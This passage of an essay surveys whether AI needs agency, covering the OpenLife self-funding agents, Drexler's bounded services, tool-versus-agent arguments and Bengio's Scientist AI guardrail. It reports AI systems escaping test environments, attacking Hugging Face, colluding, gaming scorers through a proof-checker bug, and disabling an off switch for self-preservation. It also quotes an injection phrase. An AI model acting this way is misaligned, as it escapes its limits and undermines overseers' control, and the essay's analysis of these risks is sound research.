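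The treasure test does not clearly show whether agents put survival before the task, because a dead agent cannot collect treasure. The models that always went ahead averaged 6.7 steps north on the poisoned path and 13 or 14 on the safe one, which suggests that the poison stopped them about halfway. An agent may therefore have turned back because the task looked impossible, rather than to survive. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before it died, so that only its survival was at stake.

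### Twelve weeks of OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) moved the experiment from a grid to the internet. It set up six agents with no assigned task and let them try to earn their own running costs. The first agent started in March 2026, and the paper covers about twelve weeks.

Each agent is built around an ordinary language model. Two use Claude, two use Gemini, one uses GPT and one uses a smaller model that runs locally. A timer starts the model at intervals. Because the model keeps no memory between sessions, software gives it files the agent wrote earlier about who it is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, so what it does in one session affects how it behaves in the next.

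For longer memory, the model breaks the agent's experiences into short statements and links those it classifies as related, such as a submission and its later rejection. Ordinary code follows these links to retrieve memories. Other programs check messages and wallets, suggest what the agent could do next, and prompt the model to write an assessment of how the agent's past actions turned out. The agent's metabolism is a budget. Every call to the model costs money, and the agent counts as dead when the budget runs out.

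At first the timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the file describing itself as a message to the next self that would wake up. Another agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. A third, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began to record how much they trusted each contact.

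The agents earned almost nothing. The design describes a fixed monthly budget, but in practice the agents began with $600 and ran until it was gone. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, the first income any of the agents had earned on its own. That would cover a third of one day's allowance, and it was less than half a per cent of the total funding by then, even if all six agents had shared the $600 and the allowance.

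The agents depended on people for much of the practical work as well as for money. People opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for, with help from a seventh agent that edited code under human supervision. Some of this was unavoidable, because websites require phone numbers and use puzzles designed to keep software out.

Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment. They ran no matching agents without a budget, so the effect of the metabolism is unknown. They also kept changing the design. The platform they started from included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers deleted that instruction, along with one to stay silent when idle, and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world.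 The share of messages that agents sent without a recent prompt from anyone then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the effect of the new description from behaviour that emerged by itself.

The agents could also find out about the project, and several discussed it. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prompted some of their reflections on themselves. If a language model reads that it is a living thing trying to survive, it will probably write like one, whether or not its budget is running down.

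By Di Paolo's standard, the agents did not die when they ran out of money. They carried on once the researchers started an allowance, because nothing in the model or its files had decayed. Food cannot revive an animal that has starved to death. An OpenLife agent does play a small part in producing itself, since it rewrites the files that shape its next session, but Masumori and colleagues do not claim that this amounts to autopoiesis.

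### Competence without anything at stake

An enactivist can accept that a language model repairs code and still deny that it understands what it is doing, because the model has no stake in the result. The functional answer is that the code now works. If general intelligence means the ability to solve many kinds of problems, a machine that solves them has it, whether or not it has a stake in the results.

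The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism rather than on abstract computation. They cite the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. That may be a good point about consciousness, but a simulated mathematician who proves a theorem has produced a real proof, and most of the work people want from general-purpose AI would likewise be real if a simulation did it.

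Understanding might still affect performance. Supporters of embodied cognition argue that words have no meaning for a system that has never dealt with the things they refer to. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that intelligence needs some connection to the world but denies that it needs a body. For example, a model that can read a thermometer through a scaffold can check what it writes about the temperature and correct its mistakes, even though it has nothing to lose by being wrong.

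OpenLife provides the best evidence that something is missing. Masumori and colleagues found that a language model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would help it survive. Bau (2026) writes in *The Art of Wanting* that he could believe AI can already do most of the work people are paid for, and that a machine better than people at most such work could collect the money itself. The OpenLife agents collected $5, so getting paid evidently requires more than being able to do the work, although the agents would have had a better chance if websites had given them access.

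This fits the enactive view that current models lack real autonomy, but it doesn't show that having something at stake would give them autonomy. The OpenLife agents had a budget that could run out, and they were still poor at looking after themselves. An enactivist can consistently reply that a dollar balance is no substitute for a body that decays, but nobody can test that until somebody builds Di Paolo's free artifact. A simpler explanation is that developers train models on tasks that people set, so the models get much less practice at choosing their own.

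*AGI Needs Hunger* promises predictions that experiments could refute, and a direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could run two agents with the same model, memory and instructions, but make only one of them able to run out of energy. If hunger is necessary for self-directed learning, that agent should teach itself more than the other when both face unfamiliar work. The researchers would have to compare many runs and keep the design fixed throughout.

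Masumori and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which one layer of software sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the capable problem-solver beneath it. Even if that worked, the part doing the difficult thinking would have no stake in the outcome.

### A worse tool

Di Paolo used to ask students in his courses on autonomous systems whether they really wanted an autonomous robot. He told Quanta that they probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would answer, "That's too risky for me. You go." A robot close to overheating might ask to put off a job until the next day. Real autonomy would make a robot less useful, because it would care more about existing than about finishing its owner's work.

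Some evidence suggests that survival pressure interferes with work even in agents that are far from autonomous in his sense. Hansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and others in which competing for survival made debating agents excessively competitive and worse at their task. They also cite a simulation in which survival pressure made agents cooperate more, so the effect depends on what the environment rewards.

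Di Paolo's point is strongest for work that is dangerous or never stops. Animals have needs of their own and can still be very good at other jobs. A sheepdog gets hungry and tired and avoids being trampled, but it works willingly for a farmer who feeds it and keeps it company. The farmer has to accept the dog's limits, but a firm that only wants its accounts checked would have no reason to accept similar limits in an AI.

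Masumori and colleagues hope for something like the farmer's arrangement, in which an agent that depends on people for its budget, accounts and repairs has a reason to stay on good terms with them. They report that none of their agents tried to escape its restrictions or seize resources, but this doesn't guarantee safety, because they add that people were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them. Depending on somebody else's money also gives an agent a reason to look for another source, which the OpenLife agents were asked to do.

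## General capability from many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general capability could come from a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. For example, a firm that wants its accounts checked and its contracts translated could buy two services instead of one artificial employee. No single system in the collection would need long-term goals.

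Drexler called the model Comprehensive AI Services, "comprehensive" because one of the services is developing new services. If a client needs something that no existing system can do, the development service interprets the request, asks the client questions, builds and tests a system, then improves it as users respond. In the slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, the collection can be general even if its translation program can't do accounting, provided that the development service can produce a program that can.

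Animals learn and act with the same brain, but machines can do the two separately. A company can collect driving data from thousands of cars, use it to train a better system at its headquarters, and install that system in cars that don't learn while driving. Drexler therefore thinks that human learning is a misleading model for AI. Advanced AI is usually pictured as a rational agent pursuing its goals, which he describes as an idealised human decision maker.

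AI research could speed itself up in the same way. One service might find better training methods, and another might use them to build better research tools. The technology would improve quickly without any machine rewriting itself.

Translation is Drexler's main example of knowledge without agency. A superb translator would need to know a lot of chemistry, law and psychology, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Drexler argues that self-preservation and similar instrumental goals come from final goals about the indefinite future, and that a translator gains nothing by continuing to run after it finishes the text. He adds that training for quality and low cost would discourage a system from doing anything besides its task. This holds only for what the developers measure. If a system can raise its score by cheating, training may encourage it to cheat.

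### Developing a drug, service by service

Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer that might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replies that there is no good reason to treat medical research as a single task, since it consists of many jobs, and the law already makes particular people responsible for some of them.

Suppose that a health agency wants a drug for an infection that resists existing antibiotics. Drexler's plan for an engineering design system, applied to this case, might look like this:

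| Service | Where its task ends | What it remembers | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | A written specification | The conversation | The agency approves the specification |
| Proposing molecules | A ranked list | Nothing itself; it uses a shared library of past designs | Researchers choose which molecules to make |
| Predicting toxicity | A score for each molecule | Nothing; developers retrain it on new results | Researchers decide how much risk is acceptable |
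| Running laboratory tests | A set of results | A log of the experiment | Laboratory staff approve the plan and budget |
| Planning a clinical trial | Several designs, with costs and risks | Nothing itself; it uses the shared library | Regulators and an ethics committee |
| Monitoring patients | A report on side effects | Patient records | Doctors and regulators |
| Building a missing service | A tested product | Results from earlier projects | The agency decides whether to use it |

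The agency has the goal of curing the infection, and none of the services needs to share it. Most of the knowledge is in the library, so the operators could replace the toxicity predictor overnight and lose very little. The predictor would have no reason to resist, because staying in use would not improve any of its scores. Drexler considers human oversight part of the work, since people have to say what they want and the law requires human approval for experiments on patients.

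The arrangement is less convincing when the services have to be coordinated. Drexler expects AI to take over project management too, and a system that must bring a drug to market within ten years has a long-term goal, so it would have the same reason to prevent a shutdown as a robot with ten steps to complete. The agency could assign it one stage at a time and decide after each whether to continue, but the project would then have to keep waiting for the agency. Drexler says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in such systems.

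### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a simpler proposal seven years earlier. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for assuming that general AI would have to be an agent. His alternative was a system like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but does nothing to make the driver follow it.

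In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it with an explanation. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, because nothing in its instructions rewards it for getting the action carried out. Nearly all software could already run this way, so he thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default.

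Some people had objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. If its recommendations proved reliable, people could gradually let it skip some approvals. This is sensible, but it could also turn the tool into an agent over time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that the proposal was much easier to describe in English than to write in code. A general planner would have to work out what the user wanted, predict the results of each plan, search an enormous number of plans and explain its choice. People might be unable to check the explanation. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist could not tell by reading a DNA sequence that the resulting protein would cure cancer. Yudkowsky also pointed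 out that most software acts without the user's approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture. He argued that such a planner was not the obvious solution and that making it safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe, but he didn't claim that it was impossible or no safer than an agent.

Drexler later offered a partial answer to the worry about misleading explanations. Let V(a) be the value of plan a if the client follows it, and P(a) the chance that the client does. An adviser that is rewarded for results will choose the plan with the highest

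P(a) × V(a)

and can raise P(a) by frightening or flattering the client. Suppose that a good plan is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while a worse plan, worth 6, can be made to sound so urgent that 95 per cent of clients would accept it. The adviser expects 5 from the good plan and 5.7 from the worse one, so it recommends the worse one. Drexler would reward it for V(a) alone, which removes the reason to manipulate anyone. He concedes that companies competing for customers may prefer advice that sounds appealing.

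Language models were better evidence for Karnofsky's view than Google Maps was, because the first popular chatbots had very broad knowledge and did little except answer. But they also showed that his distinction between displaying a plan and carrying it out gives little protection, since a programmer can easily write a scaffold that carries out the model's plan instead of displaying it.

### Why tools might become agents

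In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect this replacement. One is that people are slow. If software speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor of k, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for a financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. A rival that removes the person will win the trades. Branwen adds that people eventually become poor supervisors. In chess contests where each team combined people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

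Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to get somewhere, and would happily be driven there. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

His other reason is that agents learn and reason better. Suppose a drug works only above some unknown dose between 0 and 1 gram. A system that chooses each dose can test the middle of the remaining range every time and find the threshold to within a thousandth of a gram after ten tests. A system given random doses would typically need about 2,000 tests to do as well. Branwen cites a general result in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

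He finds the same advantage in systems that choose which part of an input to focus on, or how long to spend on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and could try moves it had not learned from people.

Branwen also offers a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose just to give advice. The proof is right about ability, but it leaves out safety and the cost of testing. *Tools want to become agents* gives a related argument. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan for using the available resources, the tool itself may be the most useful resource, so the best plan may be to let it do the work.

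Branwen's argument about learning is weaker than it looks because he counts almost any choice as agency. A program that picks the next dose to test doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the test, and a translation program can focus on a difficult word without having any goal that involves the reader. AlphaGo's practice was confined to games of Go. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit he describes from bounded systems. His argument about delay is harder to answer because it depends on what customers will pay for.

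### Drexler's case for keeping people in charge

Branwen lists *Reframing Superintelligence* as the opposing view, but Drexler accepts much of Branwen's argument. He agrees that developers can use reinforcement learning, and even train curious systems in open-ended environments, then apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks. He also agrees that people will give up control where delay has serious consequences, as in missile defence and financial trading.

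He expects people to keep control of larger decisions, such as a country's military strategy, which allow more time for thought and where quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one almost immediately. In his view, research on algorithms could move fast with little supervision while people concentrated on the products that affect the outside world.

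But small decisions can add up to a strategy. A coding agent that spends a month choosing file formats and outside software may largely determine what a company can build next year, even if the managers never delegated a strategic decision to it.

Drexler also claims that a general agent would offer no compelling value, because a full set of services could do the same work. But instructing those services is also work, and an investor who wants a machine to make money while she sleeps would pay extra for one that needed no instructions. Even if most customers preferred services, a few people could still build dangerous agents, and Drexler warns that advanced services might help them do it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who had built safe general AI out of tools could easily use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. It quotes a later post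 in which Drexler says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

In *From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues agree with Drexler that high capability doesn't strictly require agency. They mention systems that only answer questions and "myopic" systems that pursue only immediate rewards. But they side with Branwen about what companies will build. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to do without it. Judging from this incentive rather than from measurements, they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents.

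*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that developers can't keep a model docile just by wanting it to be, since training on harder tasks tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

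### Coding and research agents in 2025 and 2026

Today's coding and research agents mostly resemble Drexler's services in who sets their goals and when their work ends, but they work much more like agents.

Drexler was wrong to expect fairly specialised components, with different design methods for circuits, aircraft and molecules. Developers now use the same broad language model for many kinds of work. He later wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted. His defence is reasonable because one network can provide many separate services. A model that translates a lease for one customer doesn't need to retain any of it when it repairs code for the next.

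Several of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are bounded tasks. AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another project found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. In medicine, groups of agents have held tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. This resembles the cycle of proposing and scoring designs at the centre of Drexler's plan. Each task produces something people can inspect, and none requires an agent that carries on afterwards for its own purposes.

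There is also little sign so far that persistent goals make agents more useful to customers. The OpenLife agents, which ran for weeks without an assigned task, earned only $5 from a stranger.

But the Bun project also shows how hard it is to supervise a bounded task. Finishing in two weeks means translating about 36,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully. People can still test whether the new program works, but they can't approve each decision. Waiting for their approval would cause the delay that Branwen described, and the easiest way to avoid that delay is to stop asking for approval.

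The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence against Drexler's view. The OpenAI agents responsible were taking a test, which is a bounded task, but they acted far outside it.

Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are unlikely to be isolated. Developers give a group of agents some goals, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When the usual methods fail, the agents begin to coordinate, sometimes through unintended channels, and look for other ways to succeed, including some the scorer wasn't built to detect. The agents don't need a long-term goal to do this. Drexler argued that deceptive collusion between AI systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions, but large groups of agents working towards the same score now seem to be an ordinary way of using AI.

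An experiment by Paglieri and others, which Genewein and colleagues describe, is more encouraging for Drexler, who had hoped that separate AI systems would check one another. The researchers asked a group of agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents then objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They couldn't stop the cheating because the researchers had given them no way to punish it or to call in a person who could.

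## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

Drexler hoped to keep AI under control by giving each system a bounded task. Yoshua Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that could answer questions about almost anything but would have no preference about what happens in the world. He and his co-authors outlined it without equations in February 2025, and that June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added the mathematics and a formal argument for its safety.

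The main component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", which the Predictor answers with 0.05. The statement could also be about chemistry, contract law or why a friend is angry, so the Predictor's knowledge would be general. Of the three parts of agency, it would have a lot of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals.

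### The case against imitation and reward

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that AI researchers have pursued intelligence and agency together because they took human cognition as their model. A machine that only explains the world might not need the agency that animals need to survive. Building such a machine would mean changing how machines learn, because the two usual methods, imitation and reward, can both give a machine goals.

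Pretraining teaches a model to write what a person would write, and people often write to get something they want. Even a model with only ordinary human flaws could be dangerous, since many copies of it could run at once and share information much faster than people can talk. Imitation also teaches a model what people say rather than what is true, so if most people who mention a subject repeat a myth about it, the most likely continuation is that myth.

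Reinforcement learning introduces goals more directly. Designers may specify the wrong goal, or the model may learn a different one that earned the same rewards in training. A very capable model might also take control of the reward itself. If honest work earned an average of 0.8 points a day and tampering with the scoring software earned 1, tampering would earn 200 more points over 1,000 days, as long as nobody repaired the software or switched the model off. The model would therefore have an incentive to prevent both. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that combining tampering with self-preservation is the best way to maximise reward when it is feasible.

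They call goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified "implicit agency". In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio said that training today's models is "more like growing a plant or animal", because developers provide the right conditions but don't fully control the result.

The shutdown experiments give some support to both halves of this argument, but they don't show that imitation and reward must lead to dangerous goals, since clearer instructions and further training removed much of the misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the precautionary principle, which recommends caution when a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. That is a good reason to develop an alternative, even if current methods turn out to be safer than they fear.

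### Separating what people say from what is true

The first step is to sort the training data. Software would record direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It would record almost everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a particular person or organisation said something at a particular time and place.

For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary language model learns from this text how to continue it convincingly. The Predictor would learn only the fact that the Society made this claim, and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It should give the claim a tiny probability of being true, because it conflicts with nearly all the other data.

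Some text makes no claim about the world. "Hello!" would become the fact that somebody said hello, and "Red is the best color" would become a fact about the speaker's taste. Likewise, a computer's plea for its life in a science-fiction story would become a fact about the story. The Predictor could learn that writers often give computers such lines, without itself learning to plead for its life.

### How the Predictor reaches an answer

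The Predictor's output, Q(y | x), is its estimate of the probability of a statement y in a context x. Training tries to bring it as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here D is the sorted data. To get the posterior, one starts with a broad set of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and updates their probabilities on all the data. Nobody can do this calculation exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

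An invented example shows how the Predictor could learn from people it has no reason to trust. Suppose that a new drug has a 30 per cent chance of working, and that its manufacturer would announce success 95 per cent of the time if it worked and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that it works is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

An independent trial then reports a benefit. If such trials report a benefit 80 per cent of the time when a drug works and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the probability that this drug works rises to about 92 per cent. The manufacturer's announcement is weak evidence because the manufacturer would probably have made it even if the drug didn't work.

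A network's immediate answer can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar question. A second trained component, the Explainer, therefore proposes hypotheses that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. If somebody asks whether a bridge will close this year, the Explainer might propose that one of its cables is corroded. Suppose that the Predictor gives corrosion a probability of 0.2, and closure a probability of 0.9 with corrosion and 0.1 without it. The combined answer is

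0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The user would receive the hypothesis with the number and could send an engineer to inspect the cable. In practice, the system would average over a sample of such hypotheses.

Whenever the data record that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its hypotheses. This would train the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true on subjects such as history, where the data contain few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts because one fact can explain many records. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous explains both the hospital's report and the warning on the bottle. This is plausible for poisons, but a textbook error that many writers copied can also explain many records. The Predictor would need other evidence to detect the error.

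They also argue that the design is in principle at least as powerful as a language model, because one could calculate the probability of the next word by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it. But they have not shown that anyone can train a Predictor to perform as well as a language model. They also would not start from a pretrained language model, although that is the quickest known way to give a system broad knowledge.

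Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its best estimate regardless of what effect the answer will have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance because the data are poor. The researchers are especially concerned about false confidence, such as giving a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the ideal posterior is below 90 per cent. They prove that such errors become vanishingly rare with enough computing power, but the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior.

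### Consequence invariance

An accurate predictor could still try to influence events. LawZero imagines a player for Brazil in the World Cup who also has to predict the result. He can be right by predicting a defeat and then deliberately playing badly. A machine whose forecasts affected events might learn to do the same if its developers rewarded it whenever a forecast came true.

To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after the Predictor gives it. They call this consequence invariance. Developers would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data. They would not be allowed to choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because this would favor a version that made its own forecasts come true.

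One question can illustrate how training would work under each method. A woman asks how likely it is that her planned restaurant will still be in business five years after it opens. In the data, 20 of 100 similar restaurants lasted that long. Suppose that 80 per cent of users in her position would approve of an encouraging answer and 40 per cent would approve of a discouraging one.

| Answer | Users who approve (higher is better) | Average squared error on the 100 restaurants (lower is better) |
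|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 80% | 0.65 |
| 20 per cent | 40% | 0.16 |

Training on approval would make the flattering answer more likely, although nobody intended this. Raters who checked the figures would make approval a better guide, but they would still reward false answers they couldn't recognise as false. Training on the records would favour 20 per cent, whether or not she liked the answer and whatever she then did with her savings. Squared error is one suitable score for this. The paper doesn't specify a formula, but it requires that the Bayesian posterior alone gets the best possible score.

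The Predictor could still forecast the consequences of its own answers if asked. The rule forbids developers from training it to give answers that lead to the consequences they prefer, and they must treat a released answer like any other event whose effects it can predict.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. Suppose that a counter starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right each turn, and that the Predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast probability of a step to the right exceeds one half when the counter is at position z. If left and right are otherwise alike, a predictor with no preference must satisfy

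b(−z) = −b(z)

which means that b(0) = 0. A predictor that was trying to bring the counter to +5 would have to push it to the right from 0, so it would break the rule. But a predictor that always pushed the counter back towards 0 would satisfy the rule, because that target looks the same from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyse, and that the rule is difficult to check by observing a finished system.

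Developers may add later events to the data for a new version of the Predictor. Even if every training run followed the rule, the consequences of the Predictor's answers could still influence later versions through the market. Customers might keep choosing the versions whose answers made them money, and companies might build their next versions on those, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed.

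### How the guardrail works

The Predictor itself would answer any valid question, including one about poisons. The scaffold therefore checks each answer before releasing it. It obtains two more estimates from the Predictor: the probability of some specified harm if the system gives the answer, p₁, and the probability if it gives none, p₀. People decide beforehand what counts as harm. The scaffold then calculates the increase in log-odds:

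Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the user gets no prediction. Suppose that answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular threshold, but the choice of 1 gives these results:

| Chance of harm without an answer | Chance of harm with it | Increase in log-odds | Result |
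|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Released |
| 30% | 40% | 0.4 | Released |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.3 | Withheld |

The third result is worrying because the scaffold releases an answer that adds ten percentage points to the chance of harm, compared with 0.9 points in the first case. It releases the answer because the proportional increase in the odds is small. A designer could fix this with a separate limit on the absolute increase. The last result is probably too strict, though the paper's definitions treat all probabilities below some floor as equal, and a high enough floor would allow the answer.

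Small risks can also accumulate. Six answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass, but if the increases added up, the chance of harm would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a real system would also need an overall limit, but they leave how to divide it among answers to later work. They also assume that giving no answer is safe, which may not be true when a doctor urgently needs to know a dose.

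In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user never receives it. The scaffold could apply the same check to actions proposed by a separate AI agent and block any that looked too dangerous.

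### The 2026 safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if nothing in it rewards dangerous behaviour. The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would together raise the log-odds of the chosen harm beyond an overall limit.

The argument sorts all possible predictors into groups according to how far they are from the ideal posterior. It then considers how common the dangerous ones would be in each group if networks came straight from their random starting values, before any training. Let R be the largest such fraction in any group, and let C be the most by which training multiplies the fraction in any group. At every stage of training,

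probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues say neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

The proof is a few lines long because it mostly multiplies two quantities that the assumptions already limit. The substantive argument is about why R and C should be small.

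R should be small because a serious harm would require many errors that all pointed the same way. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy people severely ill, the chatbot might have to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the guardrail would have to pass them all. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

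0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A predictor might fail to detect that the chatbot was gradually cutting people off from their friends, and so pass all 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a group had this blind spot, R would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't require independence. But without independence, there is much less reason to believe that R is extremely small.

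C should be small because consequence invariance means that training contains no signal that points towards harm. Training might still favour some harmless-looking feature that dangerous predictors happen to share. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the assumption that they are rare, but failing to find any would not prove it.

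Another limitation is that the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no sign of a new hazard, the posterior may miss it, and a predictor that caused it could still count as safe. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, while the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

A simpler argument does not need the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior is safe behind the same guardrail. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues presented this as a major advantage over current systems, which they thought became more deceptive as developers used more computing power. The later shutdown tests gave only mixed support for that view of current systems. The simpler argument also does not show that a Predictor still far from the ideal is safe, and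 any real Predictor will have finite computing power.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The whole design depends on separating facts from claims, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what the separation must achieve, and there is no finished algorithm for it. Mistakes would be serious because the Predictor treats everything recorded as fact as true.

The boundary between facts and claims is also hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but they would treat scientific theories that people communicate as claims. LawZero counts the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as a fact. Scientists inferred both of these true statements from many observations, and a procedure that accepts them as facts might also accept a less secure inference. Bengio and colleagues reply that the software should record anything doubtful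 as a claim. That would keep out many errors, but it would also leave the Predictor with fewer facts for checking everything else.

The sorting may protect the system from a common attack on chatbots. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", a chatbot may follow them, but the Predictor would only treat them as words that somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect partial protection but have not yet demonstrated it.

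Moral statements also enter the data as claims, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the Predictor would discover which are true. LawZero says its method produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The Predictor could estimate whether an action would break a moral principle without caring about the principle. Whether the system did any good would therefore depend on the people who defined harm and set the threshold.

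The formal argument does not cover deliberate misuse. The guardrail might stop an ordinary user from making a toxin, but an operator who controlled the scaffold could remove the guardrail. An honest estimate that a procedure has a 55 per cent chance of success would be very useful to a poisoner, perhaps more useful than a chatbot's advice, which could be false.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

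A programmer could turn the Predictor into an agent with a short loop of code. The code lists some possible actions, gets the Predictor's estimate of how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the one with the highest estimate, and repeats. The system would then have a goal, even though the Predictor within it would still have none of its own.

Such a system could also acquire the instrumental goals that the Predictor lacks. For the earlier robot with ten steps to complete, an honest Predictor would estimate that disabling the off switch raises the chance of finishing from 60 to 100 per cent. Code that chose the action with the higher chance of finishing would disable the switch.

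In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues consider a related objection, that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments, ask questions and use tools, so it would have to be an agent. They reply that the scaffold or a person can take these actions instead of the Predictor. The system could search a database or run a simulation if this made its answer to the current question more accurate, but the Predictor would receive the result only as information. Software would sort any new document into facts and claims before the Predictor received it. If a trained component chose the tools, its developers would have to define success as better prediction rather than as some effect on the world.

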